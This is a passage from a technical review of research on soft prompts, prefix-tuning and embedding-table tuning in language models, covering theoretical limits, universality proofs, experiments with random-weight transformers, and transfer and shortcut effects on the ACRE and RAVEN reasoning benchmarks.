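|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | none |
| Prefix with a weight of 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| New embedding for token 2 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.05 | none |

Apart from a scaling factor, the attention score between two tokens is $x_i^{\top} H x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors and $H$ is the product of the query and key matrices. A prefix changes none of these three. Applying LoRA to the query and key matrices changes $H$. Embedding-table tuning changes $x_i$ and $x_j$, and so do the image encoders in the puzzle experiments, which produce the content vectors from scratch. The limit on attention ratios therefore doesn't cover the ACRE and RAVEN results of Yun and colleagues.

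In table tuning, each token has only one vector, which every attention head in the first layer uses to compute its query, key and value. A change that makes "cylinder" draw more attention in one head may therefore disturb the other heads, whereas LoRA can adjust the heads separately.

### Where the exact limit stops

The derivation assumes that the content vectors entering a layer are the same with and without the prefix. This is true in the first layer. But the prefix shifts that layer's output at every content position, so the second layer receives different content vectors.

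Petrov and colleagues work out the effect for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives the prefix in the first layer, and let $\mu = W_V v$. Up to scaling, the score in the second layer is

$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^{\top}H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j,$$

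where $H$ now belongs to the second layer. The last term is the original score, scaled down. The term with $\mu^{\top}Ht_j$ depends on the token that receives the attention, so it can raise some tokens above others. A bonus of $\ln 4$ on the second token's score would multiply its weight by four, from 3 to 12, which is what the new embedding did in the example.

So a prefix can change attention ratios from the second layer on, though a weaker restriction remains. The prefix can make a token more or less prominent, but it doesn't change the only term that compares the contents of the two tokens. Retraining $H$ can change that term.

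The exact result for a soft prompt covers only the first of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers. With prefix-tuning, the formula holds at every layer for the content vectors that arrive there, but the prefixes in earlier layers have already changed those vectors. Petrov and colleagues argue that deeper models remain limited in practice, but they support this with small experiments, not a proof.

The position of the added vectors also matters. Vectors at the front of the text can't collect information from it, because the mask prevents them from attending to later tokens. SoftCoT and LTPO put their vectors after the question, where they can collect information from it and pass it on to the answer. Petrov and colleagues say their results may not carry over to soft prompts in that position.

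### A model that could only sort upwards

To test the theory, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits between 0 and 7 into ascending order. It got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and a prefix of one vector reached 0%.

The attention patterns fit the theory. The original model attended to the smallest numbers first, and full fine-tuning reversed this. With the prefix, the model still attended to the smallest numbers first but had less attention left for them.

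Another one-layer model, with four heads, learned four tasks at once: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A single-vector prefix was enough to select a task, with accuracies of 95%, 90%, 95% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel, and that the prefix determines which result the feed-forward layer uses.

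A larger model with 40 layers was trained on the same four tasks. With a prefix, it sorted the numbers in ascending order and added one to each with 93% accuracy, although it had not been trained to do both together. But its accuracy was only 1% when it had to replace each number with how often that number occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

On a four-layer model that had learned the same tasks, LoRA reached 92% on counting, while a prefix with exactly the same number of trained parameters reached 0%. The prefix's failure is therefore not simply due to having too few parameters.

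Petrov and colleagues say the failure occurs because counting needs new attention patterns. But they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, so the query and key matrices stayed frozen. Those matrices could evidently support counting once the vectors reaching them had changed. This is encouraging for methods that change the content vectors. However, an embedding table can change them only at the input, while a retrained feed-forward layer changes them in the middle of the network, where they already depend on context.

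A thought experiment illustrates what table tuning might do for the sorting model. Swapping the embeddings of 0 and 7, of 1 and 6, and so on would make the frozen model treat the largest digits as the smallest and attend to them first. It would still print the wrong digits because the output layer has not changed, but swapping that layer's rows in the same way would fix this. The model would then sort in descending order with every block frozen. It would do so by applying its existing sorting ability to relabelled input, and the new embeddings would add only the relabelling.

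Petrov and colleagues propose using prefix-tuning to test what a model can do, because a model that fails a task even with a tuned prefix probably lacks a skill the task needs. By the same reasoning, success with a prefix suggests that the model already had the skills. Success with a tuned embedding table is weaker evidence, because tuning the table can also change which tokens attend to which in the first layer. All these models were trained on at most four tasks, but a language model has far more skills to combine, so it is hard to say in advance what a prefix couldn't make it do.

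### Models built so that a prompt controls everything

In an apparently contrary result from the 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer that can produce any sequence of $N$ tokens, depending on a single input vector. If that vector can be chosen freely, the model can produce all $V^N$ sequences, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, whereas a model that starts from an ordinary token and always picks the most likely next token can produce at most $V$.

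The trick is to write the answer into the vector. To get the tokens $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$, one uses

$$v = \left(\frac{Y_1 - 1}{V}, \dots, \frac{Y_N - 1}{V}\right).$$

If the vocabulary has ten tokens and the model should write tokens 4, 8 and 1, the vector is (0.3, 0.7, 0). At each step, the model picks out the next entry and converts it back into a token. A similar construction handles one-token questions, using a vector with one entry for each possible question, where the model looks up the answer.

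Real models can also produce more continuations from a free vector than from a token, though by a much smaller margin. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying one free vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that one attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired, given a long enough prefix. The same weights work for every function, and only the prefix changes.

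After the first paper, Petrov looked for a pair of functions that no single transformer could compute with different prompts, could not find one, and ended up proving the opposite. Petrov describes this in *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), a doctoral thesis that includes both papers.

The construction works like estimating the temperature in a town from nearby weather stations. Each prefix vector holds a location $p_k$ and the value $f(p_k)$ of the target function there. For an input $x$, the head computes

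$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda \langle x,\,p_k\rangle}\, f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\lambda \langle x,\,p_k\rangle}},$$

an average in which locations close to $x$ count most. A larger $\lambda$ gives the nearest ones more influence. This doesn't contradict the limit on attention ratios, because the input attends only to the prefix and the ratios among the content tokens never come into it. For functions of a whole sequence of $T$ vectors, the construction needs $T+2$ attention layers.

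The prefixes can be extremely long. The number of vectors in Petrov's bound grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $m$ is the dimension of the sphere. In the smallest case the theorem covers, $m = 8$, the bound grows as $\epsilon^{-378}$, so halving the error multiplies it by $2^{378}$, a number with 114 digits. Petrov points out that the true requirement may be much lower.

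*Ask, and it shall be given*, a 2025 conference paper, similarly proves that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

### Why existence proofs say little about a given model

These theorems all prove that weights exist for which every task has a suitable prompt. LLaMA2-7B's weights are already given, and the theorems don't establish which tasks have a suitable prompt with those weights. The answer depends on what the weights do. If a feed-forward layer destroys all the information it receives, for example, no prefix can restore it, as the 2023 paper notes. According to Petrov's thesis, the construction for sequences is highly unlikely to occur in a model trained on real data.

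Training may also be unable to find a suitable prompt even if one exists. In the constructions above, the researcher writes the prompt directly from a complete description of the function. For ACRE, such a description would include the answer to every possible puzzle, so a language model would be unnecessary.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows how to calculate a soft prompt that makes a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate a given function. The method works for almost any such weights, as long as the function doesn't change too abruptly. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier results as holding only for specially built weights.

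Their method again averages the function's known values at nearby points. The random weights don't naturally measure distance, so Hsu and Lai solve a set of linear equations to find prompt vectors whose attention scores behave like measures of distance. With $n$ vectors, the error shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the input varies and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how smooth the function is. When $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 10$, halving this error takes about 64 times as many vectors.

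This makes soft prompts look more powerful, but it is bad news for elicitation as a general explanation of why they work. A random layer has no skills to elicit. When it computes the right function, the information about that function came from the prompt, which contains its values at $n$ points. So if a soft prompt succeeds on a task, that alone doesn't show that the model could do the task before. One also has to ask how much the prompt could have stored. (The theorem covers one layer and numerical functions, and nobody has proved anything similar for puzzles in a 32-layer language model.)

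### How much a prompt can store

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove a universality theorem and several limits. They divide inputs and outputs into a grid, which leaves only finitely many functions. Their universal model contains all of these functions, and the prompt selects which one to compute. With two input numbers, two output numbers and ten possible values for each, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so the model has to contain $100^{100}$ functions.

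The theoretical limits apply to models that were not designed to be controlled by a prompt. For a given single-layer transformer, there are very small datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorize. These datasets contain different texts that share a token but need different outputs at that token.

The attention formula shows where the difficulty comes from. If two texts end in the same token, that token has the same query in both, so the prompt adds exactly the same thing to both calculations. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the two outputs at the last token without a prompt. In the simplest case, the content weights add up to the same total $Z$ in both texts. If the prompt's weights add up to $z$, then

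$$t'_1 - t'_2 = \frac{Z}{Z+z}\,(t_1 - t_2).$$

The prompt can move both outputs together and bring them closer to each other, but it can't push them further apart or make them differ in a new direction. Benchmark puzzles often end in the same token, so this would be a serious restriction for a one-layer model. In a deeper model, the last token's vector depends on the rest of the text by the second layer, so the argument no longer applies directly. Tuning the embedding table avoids this restriction even in one layer, because it can change $t_1$ and $t_2$ separately.

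For models with several layers, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues give conditions under which no prompt can teach the model a dataset where different inputs share an output. Their theorems concern producing an exact output vector, whereas a classifier only has to give the right token the highest score. The result therefore doesn't by itself rule out learning ACRE, which has only three answers. Lester and colleagues showed on SuperGLUE that soft prompts do learn classification tasks in practice, so the theorem can't be a general barrier to learning them.

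They also show that the number of prompt parameters a single-layer model needs grows at least in proportion to the number of examples it has to memorize, while for LoRA proportional growth is enough. Storing examples in a prompt therefore takes at least as many parameters as storing them in the weights, up to a constant factor, and may take more.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) removed the special assumptions and proved two limits for any transformer. If a prompt has $m_p$ vectors and each input-output pair has length $m$, the number of pairs the model can reliably learn from the prompt grows at most in proportion to $m_p/m$. This number also has a ceiling, however long the prompt, that depends on the model's weights and on how large the vectors may be.

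The proofs use the fact that, if the input vectors have limited size, a small change in a transformer's input can cause only a limited change in its output. Prompts that are nearly the same therefore have nearly the same effect. The ceiling exists because attention takes averages, so a very long prompt affects the output only through the overall distribution of its vectors, and adding more of them eventually stops helping.

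Meyer and colleagues sharply criticize proofs that rely on constructed models. They calculate that one such construction would need a prompt with more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to memorize two short pairs, while the universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

On a rough count, these limits don't rule out that a soft prompt stores a good part of a reasoning test's training set. Recording the answers to all 24,000 ACRE training puzzles, with three possible answers each, takes about 38,000 bits. A soft prompt of 20 vectors for LLaMA2-7B consists of 81,920 numbers, or 1.3 million bits at 16 bits each, though its usable capacity is surely lower. Success on new puzzles is evidence against memorization.

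Ordinary written prompts hold far less information. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 300 bits. Choosing Olmo's opening words from a list of 20 added at most 4.3 bits, far too little to store how to solve the MATH-500 problems.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study hard prompts, which are written prompts made of real tokens. They prove that for some sets of questions, prompts of reasonable length cannot steer any transformer to every possible set of answers. In their theorems, a prompt much shorter than the task usually doesn't help a model solve a long task that it can't already solve. A prompt much longer than the task tends to make the model give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token.

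Another of their results is that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, even when the task has a single question and answer. This means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. So if trained vectors beat all the written prompts that somebody tried, a better one may still exist. However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and the search that found Olmo's opening took little compute.

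### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, approach the problem through probability instead of attention. Suppose a model's training data come from many different processes, which they call tasks, and the model never learns which one produced a given text. The way to make the fewest errors is then to work out from the text so far which tasks are likely, and to average their predictions accordingly:

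$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\,P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\,d\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the task, $x_{<n}$ the tokens so far and $x_n$ the next token. Training rewards good predictions, so a network with enough capacity and training should come close to this ideal. A prompt then acts as additional evidence. It can make some tasks more likely and others less likely, but it can't add a task to which the model assigns zero probability.

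They trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips, each from a new coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$.

Genewein and colleagues then tried to adapt the networks to one particular coin that lands heads 20% of the time. In theory, a long prefix with one head for every four tails would do this, because it would hold the ideal predictor's estimate of the chance of heads close to 20%. A short prefix can't, because after six flips, for example, the estimate can be 12.5% or 25% but not 20%, and every further flip changes it. They tried all the six-flip prefixes, and none reached the best possible score.

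A soft prompt of six vectors did reach it, on both a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The prompt held up well on sequences of 200 flips, although it was trained on sequences of 50. Free vectors can apparently give a network more evidence than any real sequence of the same length.

The next target was a mixture of two coins, one with 20% heads and one with 80%, each used half the time. Both coins had been possible in pretraining. Even so, no prefix can turn the ideal predictor into the right one. After a prefix with $a$ heads and $b$ tails, its belief about the probability of heads, $p$, is proportional to

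$$p^{a}(1-p)^{b}.$$

This curve never has more than one peak, but representing the mixture requires two. A prefix with mostly tails favors the first coin and rules out the second. A balanced prefix puts the peak at 50%, which matches neither coin.

After five heads and five tails, both predictors give heads a probability of 50%. One more head raises this to 68% for someone who knows there are only two coins, but to 54% for the predictor from pretraining.

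This argument doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because they are not sequences of coin flips. The best soft prompt improved on the untuned network but still did not reach the optimum, even when its length was increased from 6 vectors to 25. Full fine-tuning succeeded on both networks. LoRA was tried only on the transformer, and it succeeded there too.

Genewein and colleagues also tested the method closest to embedding-table tuning. They trained only the embedding layer, only the output layer, or both. The argument about peaks doesn't rule out success with edited embeddings, because they change how the network takes in each flip instead of adding evidence before the flips. On the LSTM, two of the three variants reached the optimum for the mixture. For the transformer, the paper lists only full fine-tuning and LoRA as successful, so changing the embeddings was apparently not enough. But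 with two possible tokens there were only two embeddings to adjust, and a table with thousands of rows has many more values to tune.

The account is harder to apply to a real language model. The argument about the two coins depends on the predictor's prior. If the pretraining data had contained only those two coins, a balanced prefix would have left both possible. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that treats its prefix as a program, so that a prompt can turn it into any mixture of coins, though they call the example artificial. Internet text comes from an enormous variety of processes, many of which are themselves mixtures, and nobody can list them. For the same reason, nobody can say whether ACRE puzzles are a new task for LLaMA2-7B or a variant of something in its pretraining data.

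The Bayesian account also leaves out what soft prompts can do by acting directly on a network's internal calculations. In the same coin experiments, soft prompts worked surprisingly well even on a transformer with random weights, which had no pretraining tasks that a prompt could select.

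## Experiments that train only the embeddings of untrained networks

Training only the embeddings of an untrained network is one way to test whether an ability comes from pretraining. The experimenter gives the transformer blocks random weights, freezes them, and trains the embeddings as before. If this network still solves the task, a pretrained model's success on it is not evidence that the model learned the ability from text.

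Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random internal weights of small networks built like GPT-2 and trained only the token embeddings, the output matrix and the position embeddings, which mark each token's place in the text. Their main network had two layers, vectors of length 1,024 and about 25 million frozen weights. For ten-digit addition, they trained about 104,000 parameters, or 0.4% of the network.

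### Four tasks on random blocks

In modular addition, the network gets two numbers below 199 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 199. The retrieval task lists up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeats one marker and asks for its value. The other two tasks are adding two ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a sequence of up to 60 brackets is balanced. The table shows the median percent accuracy on new examples over ten runs.

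| Task | Random blocks, input and output trained | Random blocks, input only | Random blocks of width 16, input and output trained | Width 16, everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Retrieval | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Brackets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

When the input embeddings and output layer were both trained, the wide random network had perfect accuracy on every task. A fully trained LSTM of the same width got only 53.0% on ten-digit addition. For every task except modular addition, the researchers generated new training examples for each batch, ten million in all, so the network could not have succeeded on those tasks by memorizing examples.

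The input-only column is closer to embedding-table tuning in LLaMA2-7B, which leaves the output layer unchanged. With only the input embeddings trained, the random network failed at modular addition, getting 68.3% of the training sums right but only 1.2% of the new ones. The training set contained 95% of all ordered pairs, so for nearly every new sum, such as 20 + 57, the network had already trained on the reverse, 57 + 20, but it had not learned that the order doesn't matter.

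The random output layer is probably why modular addition is harder than retrieval when only the embeddings are trained. In retrieval, the right value is somewhere in the input, so training can give each value a vector that the blocks will carry to the right output. In modular addition, the answer usually isn't in the input, and the rows of a random output matrix have no order that a rule could use. When the output matrix was also trained, the embeddings of the numbers formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks, and addition became something like rotating around a circle. LLaMA2-7B has an advantage here because its output layer is pretrained.

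Even the input-only runs differ from tuning only the input embeddings of LLaMA2-7B, because they also trained position embeddings. LLaMA2-7B has no position embeddings and instead marks position by rotating the queries and keys. When Zhong and Andreas trained the token embeddings and the output matrix but left the position embeddings random, accuracy on ten-digit addition fell to 48.5%. They report no run that trained only the token embeddings.

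The bracket result is also less impressive than it looks, because training only the output matrix gave 92.3%, and a network whose attention only adds up all the earlier tokens reached 97.3%.

### What a random block can already do

In an untrained attention layer, the weights are small, so the attention scores are close to zero and each position takes roughly an average of everything before it. If training makes the vector for a closing bracket the opposite of the vector for an opening one, this average is zero when there are equally many of each. Checking that the counts are equal is a large part of the bracket task.

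Retrieval requires more than averaging. Zhong and Andreas found that values attended to their markers in the first layer of the trained network, and the repeated marker attended to its value in the second. Fully trained networks solve the task in a similar way.

Their explanation is that a wide random network already computes many functions in different directions of its vector space, and that training the embeddings steers the activity into a few directions in which the blocks happen to compute the right one. They call this subspace selection. On the bracket task, ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 75% to 86% of the variation in the network's vectors, depending on the layer, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for less than 5%. So the computation is not confined to a few neurons that one could remove. On retrieval, however, the top ten directions accounted for only 22% to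 31% of the variation, so the explanation fits that task less well.

A network of width 16 has few directions available, which would explain why random blocks of that size mostly failed. Training all the parameters was enough for the narrow network to learn modular addition and brackets, and partly ten-digit addition, but not retrieval, so width 16 may be too small for retrieval. The theorem by Hsu and Lai on soft prompts for random attention layers also favors wide networks, because its construction allows smaller prompt vectors when the layer is wider.

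Subspace selection should fail when a task needs many directions at once. To test this, Zhong and Andreas generated small random transformers as targets and trained the embeddings of another random network to reproduce the targets' outputs. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

Random blocks were also much worse at language. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 14 and about four equally likely tokens at each step. A fully trained network with 0.7 million parameters did as well as the random network, which had 10 million trained parameters. Increasing the number of random layers from two to four made the results worse. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on the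 subject of a boy and his toy tower, but made little sense.

Random attention may not be the main obstacle. Hsu and Lai cite a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues in which networks with frozen random attention performed competitively on language modelling. The feed-forward layers in those networks were still trainable, so the networks had somewhere to store what they learned.

ACRE looks more like the four small tasks than like story writing. It has a small vocabulary and a fixed format, and many of its puzzles can be solved with a few lookups. The solver finds the observations that include the object, then checks whether the other objects in them are known to leave the light off. These lookups may not require pretrained blocks.

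### An embedding that works as a program

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove that random blocks can in principle do far more than this. Their main theorem concerns transformers with attention layers only. If such a network has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, its output is a sum over every route through the heads:

$$T(X) = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} A^{L,h_L}\cdots A^{1,h_1}\, X\, M_{h_1\dots h_L},$$

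where $A^{l,h}$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $M$ is the product of the value and output matrices along the route. A random network has the same form, except that it starts from $XE$, where $E$ is its embedding matrix. To copy a target transformer, one needs an $E$ that makes every attention pattern and every product come out the same. Liu and colleagues show that this reduces to equations that almost any random weights allow one to solve, provided the network is wide enough. The random network then gives exactly the same output as the target on every input.

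However, the required width grows in proportion to $H^L$, because $E$ needs room for every route. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and $32^{32}$ is about $10^{48}$, but its width is only 4,096. Liu and colleagues also prove that any method that copies the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$, which for LLaMA2-7B is still about $10^{24}$. A method that produces the same output without copying those patterns might need less. They extend the construction to some kinds of feed-forward layer, but not to standard layer normalization.

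In this proof, the embedding is a program, and the random blocks only run it. Zhong and Andreas describe a similar kind of success as an ability the random network already has. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the doubt that Hsu and Lai's theorem raises about elicitation also applies to embedding tables.

Liu and colleagues also trained embeddings and output matrices on chains of lookups. In the sequence *aabccabca*, for example, the last letter is *a*, and the previous *a* is followed by *b*. The *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so the answer after two lookups is *c*. Networks with random attention, residual connections and layer normalization scored 96.1%, 85.7%, 92.6% and 89.2% for one to four lookups, where guessing gives 20%.

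Without the residual connections and normalization, random blocks reached only 29% to 35%. Fully trained attention-only networks reached 99.5% on three lookups, so attention alone is enough for that task. Liu and colleagues think suitable embeddings exist for the random blocks too, but training has trouble finding them. If so, a failure with random blocks could mean either that the blocks can't do the task or that the optimizer didn't find the right embeddings.

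### How much a tuned table could memorize

The modular addition failure shows that trained embeddings can store answers one at a time. To measure how many, Zhong and Andreas gave each of 262,144 pairs of numbers a random answer between 0 and 511. No rule connects the pairs to the answers, and each answer takes 9 bits to record. A fully trained two-layer network of width 128 learned 80.5% of them, or 2.88 bits per trained number. With random blocks, the network learned 4.5%, which works out at

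$$\frac{0.0453 \times 262{,}144 \times 9}{262{,}784} \approx 0.41 \text{ bits per trained number.}$$

In the RAVEN experiment, if the puzzles use 100 different tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the tuned embeddings could hold roughly 168,000 bits at 0.41 bits per number. Yun and colleagues had 8,000 training puzzles for a RAVEN layout, each with eight options, so recording the correct answers would take $8{,}000 \times \log_2 8 = 24{,}000$ bits, about a seventh of that capacity.

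The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two settings differ in many ways. The network in the memory test was 32 times narrower than LLaMA2-7B, and half of its trained parameters were in the output matrix, which Yun and colleagues left frozen. It was trained for 21,000 passes through its data, compared with at most 50 for the embedding table. It also had to recognize only a pair of tokens, whereas RAVEN puzzles are long texts that arrange the same few words in different ways. Each trained parameter might be more or less effective with pretrained blocks than with random ones, and the figure of 100 tokens is an assumption. Meyer and colleagues, whose limits apply to soft prompts, note that there has been very little research on how much prompt tuning can memorize.

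The near-perfect RAVEN scores on new puzzles rule out pure memorization. A model that had only memorized 8,000 RAVEN answers would have to guess on new puzzles and would score about 12.5%, just as the random network fell to 1.2% on new sums. But the embedding table could still store a regularity common to all the puzzles of one type, which would take far less space than the answers and would also work on new puzzles.

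### Soft prompts on an untrained network

A soft prompt has far fewer trainable parameters than a language model's embedding table. In their coin-flip experiments, Genewein and colleagues also trained prompts of six vectors, 768 numbers in all, for an untrained one-layer transformer. With these prompts, the network's predictions were close to optimal even when each sequence came from a new coin with an unknown bias.

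This lasted only for the 50 flips on which they had trained the prompt, and the predictions quickly got worse on longer sequences. A prompt for a pretrained network had held up well to 200 flips, but its target was easier, a single known coin, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, the difference is a reason to test tuned models on longer inputs than they were trained on, since a method learned in pretraining may carry over to those inputs better than one that a prompt produces from random weights.

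Lengthening the prompt to 25 vectors made little difference. Soft prompts had hardly any effect on an untrained LSTM, although the pretrained LSTM and transformer had behaved similarly. This may be because every position in a transformer can attend to the prompt directly, whereas an LSTM must carry the prompt's effect forward through each step. Genewein and colleagues expect that soft prompts would do only slightly worse than trained embeddings on the tasks of Zhong and Andreas, but they did not test this.

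### Pretrained and random blocks side by side

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) come closest to a proper control in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, which uses a language task. They gave small networks a question, such as "Who took a walk?", and a sentence, such as one about a dog walking in the park. The networks had to mark the words that answer the question. Griffiths and Musolesi froze the networks' blocks, which were either pretrained on Wikipedia or random, and trained the token embeddings and a small answer layer on top. In a stricter version, the only embedding they trained was the one for the separator between question and sentence. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how much the marked words overlap with the correct answer.

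| Parameters in the blocks | Random, table trained | Pretrained, table trained | Random, separator only | Pretrained, separator only | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 27.4 | 27.9 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 27.8 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 65.8 |

Pretrained blocks beat random ones by 12 to 19 points when the whole embedding table was trained. When only the separator's embedding was trained, the difference was at most 3.6 points and statistically significant only for the two larger networks. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that the larger gap reflects both what the blocks learned in pretraining and how the embeddings adapted.

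Training the whole embedding table instead of one embedding added about 12 or 13 points when the blocks were pretrained and nothing when they were random. So the tuned embeddings could not do this task by themselves, as one would expect if tuning elicits an ability. However, the random networks apparently started with random embeddings too, so some of the pretrained networks' advantage may come from their pretrained embeddings and not from their blocks.

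In *Borrowed Geometry*, the independent researcher Bektursun (2026) found a similar advantage for pretrained layers on tasks without words. Bektursun trained thin input and output layers around six frozen layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, and around six random layers of the same width. On binary addition, the pretrained layers got 20.9% of the bits wrong and the random ones 38%, where guessing gives 50%. On copying, the error rates were 18.1% and about 30%. The experiments used only two to six runs each, and the random layers followed GPT-2's design instead of Gemma's. Still, the results show that random layers are not always good enough, even for addition. Zhong and Andreas's networks learned addition perfectly, but with separately trained vectors for every token and position.

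Nobody appears to have compared pretrained and random blocks in this way on ACRE or RAVEN. Yun and colleagues report no run with random blocks, and the studies above use other tasks and mostly much smaller networks. If random blocks the size of LLaMA2-7B's also scored close to 100% on ACRE, the pretrained model's score would not be evidence of what it had learned from text. If they stayed near 33%, pretraining would be the likely source of the ability. The experimenter would have to tune the learning rate separately for each network, as in the comparisons with frozen GPT-2.

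## Tests of transfer, shuffled labels and answer shortcuts

If tuned input vectors give a model access to a general ability, they should also help on other tasks that need that ability. They should help less if they are trained on shuffled answers, which contain no information about the rules. Yun and colleagues tested both predictions on the text version of RAVEN.

### From one RAVEN layout to two others

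The simplest RAVEN layout, center-single, has one shape in each picture. The 2x2 layout can have several shapes in a grid, and the in-center layout has a small shape inside a larger one. Puzzles in these two layouts still depend on how properties such as size and color change along a row, but there are more properties to track.

Yun and colleagues first tuned LLaMA2-7B's embedding table on center-single puzzles. They then tuned the same table for another 500 steps on one of the other layouts, varying the number of training puzzles. For comparison, they started this second stage from the original pretrained table and from a table tuned on center-single puzzles with randomly shuffled answers. The transformer blocks stayed frozen throughout.

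After tuning on center-single, the table needed only 80 puzzles from a new layout to compete with the original table tuned on all 8,000. But a table first tuned on shuffled answers did almost as well. Yun and colleagues plot the results as curves and describe the gap between the tables first tuned on correct and shuffled answers only as "fairly small". They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the task's tokens appearing in the earlier training, and much less from the logic of the puzzles.

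The comparison with shuffled answers is also fairer than the comparison with the original table, because both center-single tables had an extra round of training. Some of their advantage over the original table may come from those additional steps.

### What shuffling keeps and what it removes

A shuffled puzzle has the same instruction, the same words for shapes, sizes and colors, and an answer from A to H, but the answer no longer depends on the puzzle. On new puzzles, a model trained on shuffled puzzles can do no better than give each letter a probability of about one eighth, for a loss of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. An untuned model that tends to begin its reply with something other than a letter has a higher loss, so training can still teach it the answer format.

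"Familiarity with the tokens" therefore covers at least the answer format and the new embeddings for the puzzle words. Tuning the embedding table on unrelated eight-option multiple-choice questions would show how much the format contributes, but Yun and colleagues do not report such a test.

The experiment measures what carries over to new layouts, not how the model solved center-single. The model gets nearly all the center-single puzzles right after tuning on correct answers, but after tuning on shuffled answers it would have to guess and would score about 12.5%. So the embedding table must have learned a great deal about center-single from the correct answers, even though this added little on the other layouts.

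Perhaps what the table learned only works for pictures with one shape, or perhaps it carries over but is so easy to relearn that starting with it makes little difference. The 80 answers from the new layout contain at most $80 \times \log_2 8 = 240$ bits of information. That might be enough to select a procedure that the frozen blocks can almost carry out already, but it seems far too little to build one from nothing. If a table that was never trained on a correct RAVEN answer can do well after 80 of them, either the blocks can already carry out most of the procedure or the puzzles have a very easy solution. The small gap is therefore weaker evidence against elicitation than it first appears.

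The 500 steps of further tuning also make it impossible to tell how well each table initially worked on the new layouts. Gendron and colleagues tested direct transfer with LoRA, and their model got more than half of the puzzles right on two new layouts without training on them. A model trained on shuffled answers should score about 12.5% there, so training on correct answers partly carried over for LoRA. Yun and colleagues report no such test for the embedding table.

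### Finding the right option without the puzzle

RAVEN does have a very easy solution, because the answer options often give away the right answer. These are the options for the sample puzzle that Gendron and colleagues print, in which every option is a hexagon with the same rotation:

| Option | Size | Color |
|---|---|---|
| A | tiny | white |
| B | giant | white |
| C | large | red |
| D | large | orange |
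| E | large | white |
| F | large | green |
| G | large | blue |
| H | large | yellow |

Six of the eight hexagons offered as answers are large, and white is the only color that appears more than once. Someone who picks the most common size and the most common color gets the correct answer, a large white hexagon (option E), without reading the eight patterns that make up the puzzle.

This works because each wrong option is a copy of the right one with a single property changed. Suppose $k$ of the seven wrong options change the color. The right color then appears in $8-k$ options. Each changed color appears only once, since two options with the same changed color would be identical. The right color is therefore the most common unless all seven wrong options change it. The same holds for every other property, so the trick works on any puzzle built this way unless all seven wrong options change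 the same property.

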